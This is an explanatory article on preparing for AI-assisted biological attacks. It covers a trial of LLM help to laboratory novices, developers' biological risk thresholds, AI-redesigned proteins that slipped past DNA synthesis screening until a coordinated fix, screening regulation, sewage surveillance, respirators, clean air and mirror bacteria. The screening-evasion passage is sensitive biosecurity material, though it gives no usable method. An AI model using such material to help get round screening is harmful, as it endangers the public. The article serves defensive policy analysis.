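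The models continue to improve. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from the UK's NCSC (1 December 2026), warns that their progress changes the risks for every organisation. Defenders now have to prepare for stronger models while more than 4,000 of Anthropic's earlier vulnerability reports still have no patch.

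## Preparing for AI-assisted biological attacks

The AI models that find software flaws also know a great deal of biology, and governments worry that they could help someone make a biological weapon. A few months' warning is worth much less against such an attack than against a new hacking tool. Mozilla can patch Firefox on millions of computers within days, but a vaccine, the nearest biological equivalent, takes months to develop and longer to distribute.

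Biological attackers, unlike hackers, have to make something physical. This takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and each of these gives defenders a chance to stop them. But one successful attack could be enough to cause widespread harm, because a contagious disease spreads by itself. The deaths it causes are also permanent, whereas data lost in a cyberattack can often be restored from a backup.

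### How much AI helps beginners

The best public evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without a teacher on harmless laboratory tasks chosen to represent skills that could also be misused. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

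Four people using AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). Specialists and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, and the AI users' opinion of the models fell over the weeks.

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, the result would have been about ten successes against five, a difference that could still be due to chance. The AI group got further through most of the individual steps. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

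Even an effect of that size could matter when an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose 100 groups each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of making a weapon. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5%. If AI makes each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance rises to about 13%.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks. But it tested beginners using models that are well over a year old, so it doesn't show how much today's models could help beginners or trained biologists. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, but had no authority over the design.

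Developers also test their own models. Anthropic has two risk thresholds, a lower one for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel kinds. In its September 2026 system card, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Safeguards on a closed model delay misuse only until an open-weight model can give the same help.

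### A screening flaw treated like a software flaw

Laboratories often order custom DNA from companies, many of which screen the orders. Software compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and staff check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it.

AI tools can now give a protein an unfamiliar sequence while largely preserving its shape and perhaps its effect. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft were preparing for a workshop on AI safety with the biochemist David Baker. They tested whether screening would recognise redesigned versions of a dangerous protein, and nearly all went undetected, according to The Tech (2025). An official from the US National Security Council read their paper at the workshop and advised them not to distribute it.

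As with a software flaw, the researchers worked privately on a fix with the makers and users of screening software before publishing. The wider test used more than 75,000 redesigned sequences and four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. At first, the screening missed thousands of the sequences.

A preliminary paper, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, appeared in December 2024, and *Science* published the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), on 2 October 2025. The sensitive information had stayed private for more than a year, far longer than the 90 days that software researchers have usually allowed. The full study reported that updated software was already in use and caught an average of about 97% of the sequences most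 likely to work.

Nobody knows whether the missed sequences would have been harmful, because the researchers never made the proteins. A separate laboratory study using harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be good enough to change a protein enough for the updated software to miss it while keeping the protein working.

In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues gave four updated screening systems a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two did well without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous sequences and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. The researchers warn that better design tools could eventually defeat any method that relies on resemblance to known sequences. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that predicts what a sequence does, starting with toxins,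 but no such system was ready for use in July.

Disclosure worked here partly because the flaw was in software that a small number of organisations maintained. Software researchers normally publish the technical details eventually, but in this case some data remain restricted, and anyone who wants them must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science in Geneva. The restriction makes the results harder for outsiders to check, but it is a sensible precaution because attackers could still use the details against any supplier that never installs the fix.

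Many nucleic acid suppliers may not screen at all. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the rest may screen without saying so, but better screening software will not reduce the risk from suppliers that don't use it.

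### Making screening compulsory

In 2006, American advisers recommended that the government focus on the point where customers order synthetic DNA. The government issued voluntary guidance on screening these orders in 2010. The first American rules with independent checks of the screening will take full effect in October 2027, nearly 21 years after the recommendation. Large suppliers were already screening orders in the late 2000s, so the technology was not the main cause of the delay.

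| | Legal position in late 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Compulsory for buyers with federal life-science funding, phased in by October 2027 | Two bills in Congress would cover other buyers |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 | Ministers are considering legislation |
| European Union | No EU-wide requirement | The EU expects to adopt a law in 2027 |

The White House issued the American policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that NIST will test the screening systems, where the previous policy relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances. Suppliers must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight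 years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

The policy does not bind laboratories that take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that these laboratories do about 25% of American research on human pathogens. A supplier that also serves federally funded laboratories may decide to screen everyone, but one whose customers take no federal money has little reason to pay for screening.

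The biologist Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*). In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that screening is only one of many defences and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

Congress could extend the rules to every supplier. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to write regulations. In June, leaders of American DNA companies and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*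 (2026). The AI companies have an interest in screening DNA orders because it means somewhat less depends on their own safeguards, but that doesn't make screening less useful.

Europe is further behind. An EU proposal from December 2025 would cover everyone who sells or makes synthetic DNA in the EU and allow fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue (Mehta and Hopkins, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026). Britain's options include amending existing laws to require screening (The Star, *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, 2026). American rules may affect suppliers in both places first, because US customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign suppliers will want to keep them.

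Screening appears cheap for the security it provides. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefit for every £1 spent. That figure depends on a guess about how likely an attack is, so it could be far too high or too low. The cost is easier to establish, and free screening software has reduced it.

Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030 and 90% to pass realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those caught a dangerous order, an order sent to a random supplier would have a 72% chance of being caught. More than a quarter of such orders would still get through, but an attacker who tried again would risk being reported to the police each time.

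### Watching for an outbreak

If prevention fails, defenders need to notice the outbreak early. Infected people often shed viruses and bacteria into sewage before they feel ill, and one sewage sample can cover a whole district. In 2022, routine tests of London's sewage found poliovirus although nobody had been paralysed, and health officials offered extra vaccine doses to all children aged one to nine. In New York that year, the first sign was a paralysed patient. Laboratories then found the virus in sewage collected before the patient fell ill.

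Those tests looked for a known virus. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, and a computer looks for anything unfamiliar or growing quickly. It could have helped with the Bundibugyo outbreak of 2026, which the common Ebola tests missed at first. However, most of what it reads comes from harmless bacteria. If one fragment in 100 million came from a new virus, a laboratory would have to read a billion fragments to find about ten from the virus. This makes sequencing much more expensive than a test for a single virus.

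Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak at 1,000 infections instead of 16,000 gives responders 16 more days. Adding sequencing might take months in a city that already collects sewage samples, while building a national network would take years. The evidence that sequencing would catch an unknown pathogen this early still comes mostly from models and stored samples.

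Funding monitoring between emergencies is a familiar problem. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026) treats COVID-19 as a test that existing monitoring systems failed, and discusses how to finance one that is always ready. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* set out a new approach to monitoring, and in October its *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* announced up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments to use AI against biological threats.

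### Masks and clean air

Respirators can protect people before anyone has identified the disease. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, and 80% of infections happen where people could wear masks. If respirators prevented 90% of those infections, each person would infect 0.84 others and the outbreak would shrink. If looser masks prevented 30% of them, each person would still infect about 2.3 others.

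Trials show smaller benefits, largely because people don't wear masks all the time. In a trial with about 342,000 adults in Bangladesh, a campaign raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and reduced confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 by roughly a tenth. In a large American trial, health workers with N95 respirators caught flu about as often as those with surgical masks. Both trials concerned diseases that most people survive. People would probably wear respirators more carefully during a deadlier outbreak, but nobody has tested this.

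Stockpiling reusable rubber respirators with replaceable filters would prevent much of a respirator shortage like the one in 2020. If each costs $30 and lasts ten years in storage, equipping 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, or $150 million a year, plus the cost of filters. A government could buy that many over a few years, but not in the first weeks of a pandemic.

Clean indoor air protects people without requiring them to do anything. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or disable airborne germs. If a room's ventilation provides two air changes an hour, adding a filter equivalent to four more cuts the concentration of germs by two-thirds. Cleaning the air gives less protection against germs from someone coughing at the next desk.

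Researchers at a hospital in Lima piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs. When the air was untreated, 35% of the animals caught the disease, compared with 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward. A later trial of ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes found a smaller and less certain benefit, perhaps because residents also caught infections in rooms without lamps.

Portable filters can be in place within weeks, but refitting a country's schools, offices and hospitals to clean their air would take many years. Building owners therefore have to start long before they know of any particular threat. The expense is easier to justify than most stockpiles, because cleaner air should also reduce colds and flu every winter.

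### A capability that scientists want nobody to build

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of each main type. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that someone might eventually create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to mirror bacteria. These bacteria could perhaps infect people, animals and plants, and the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack them. The scientists thought the capability was at least a decade away and would need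 large investments.

Ten years is a very long lead time, but the scientists doubted that defenders could use it well. Drugs might save some patients, but nobody could treat every wild animal and plant. The scientists, some of whom had previously hoped to make mirror cells themselves, therefore recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria and that funders not support attempts to do so, unless new evidence shows that the danger is small.

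Other scientists object that this is premature. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, compared it to banning the transistor for fear that it would lead to cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, who studies mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, argues that mirror organisms are still far off and that broad restrictions would hold back useful research. Mirror molecules might make good medicines, for example, because the body breaks them down slowly. Critics also question whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food in nature.

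The warning about mirror organisms rests on inference from ordinary biology. Making one would be the most direct test, but that is a poor reason to do it, since a mistake might be irreversible. The objection that restrictions could hold back medicines is stronger, but the *Science* article recommends against making organisms and would not restrict most work on mirror molecules. Deciding which intermediate steps to restrict is harder, because some are useful for making both medicines and mirror organisms.

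This restraint is much easier to maintain while the work needs a large team and years of funding, because a handful of funders can stop such a project by refusing to pay for it. If better tools, including AI, make the work cheap, governments would have to watch many more laboratories, so they have good reason to agree on limits now.
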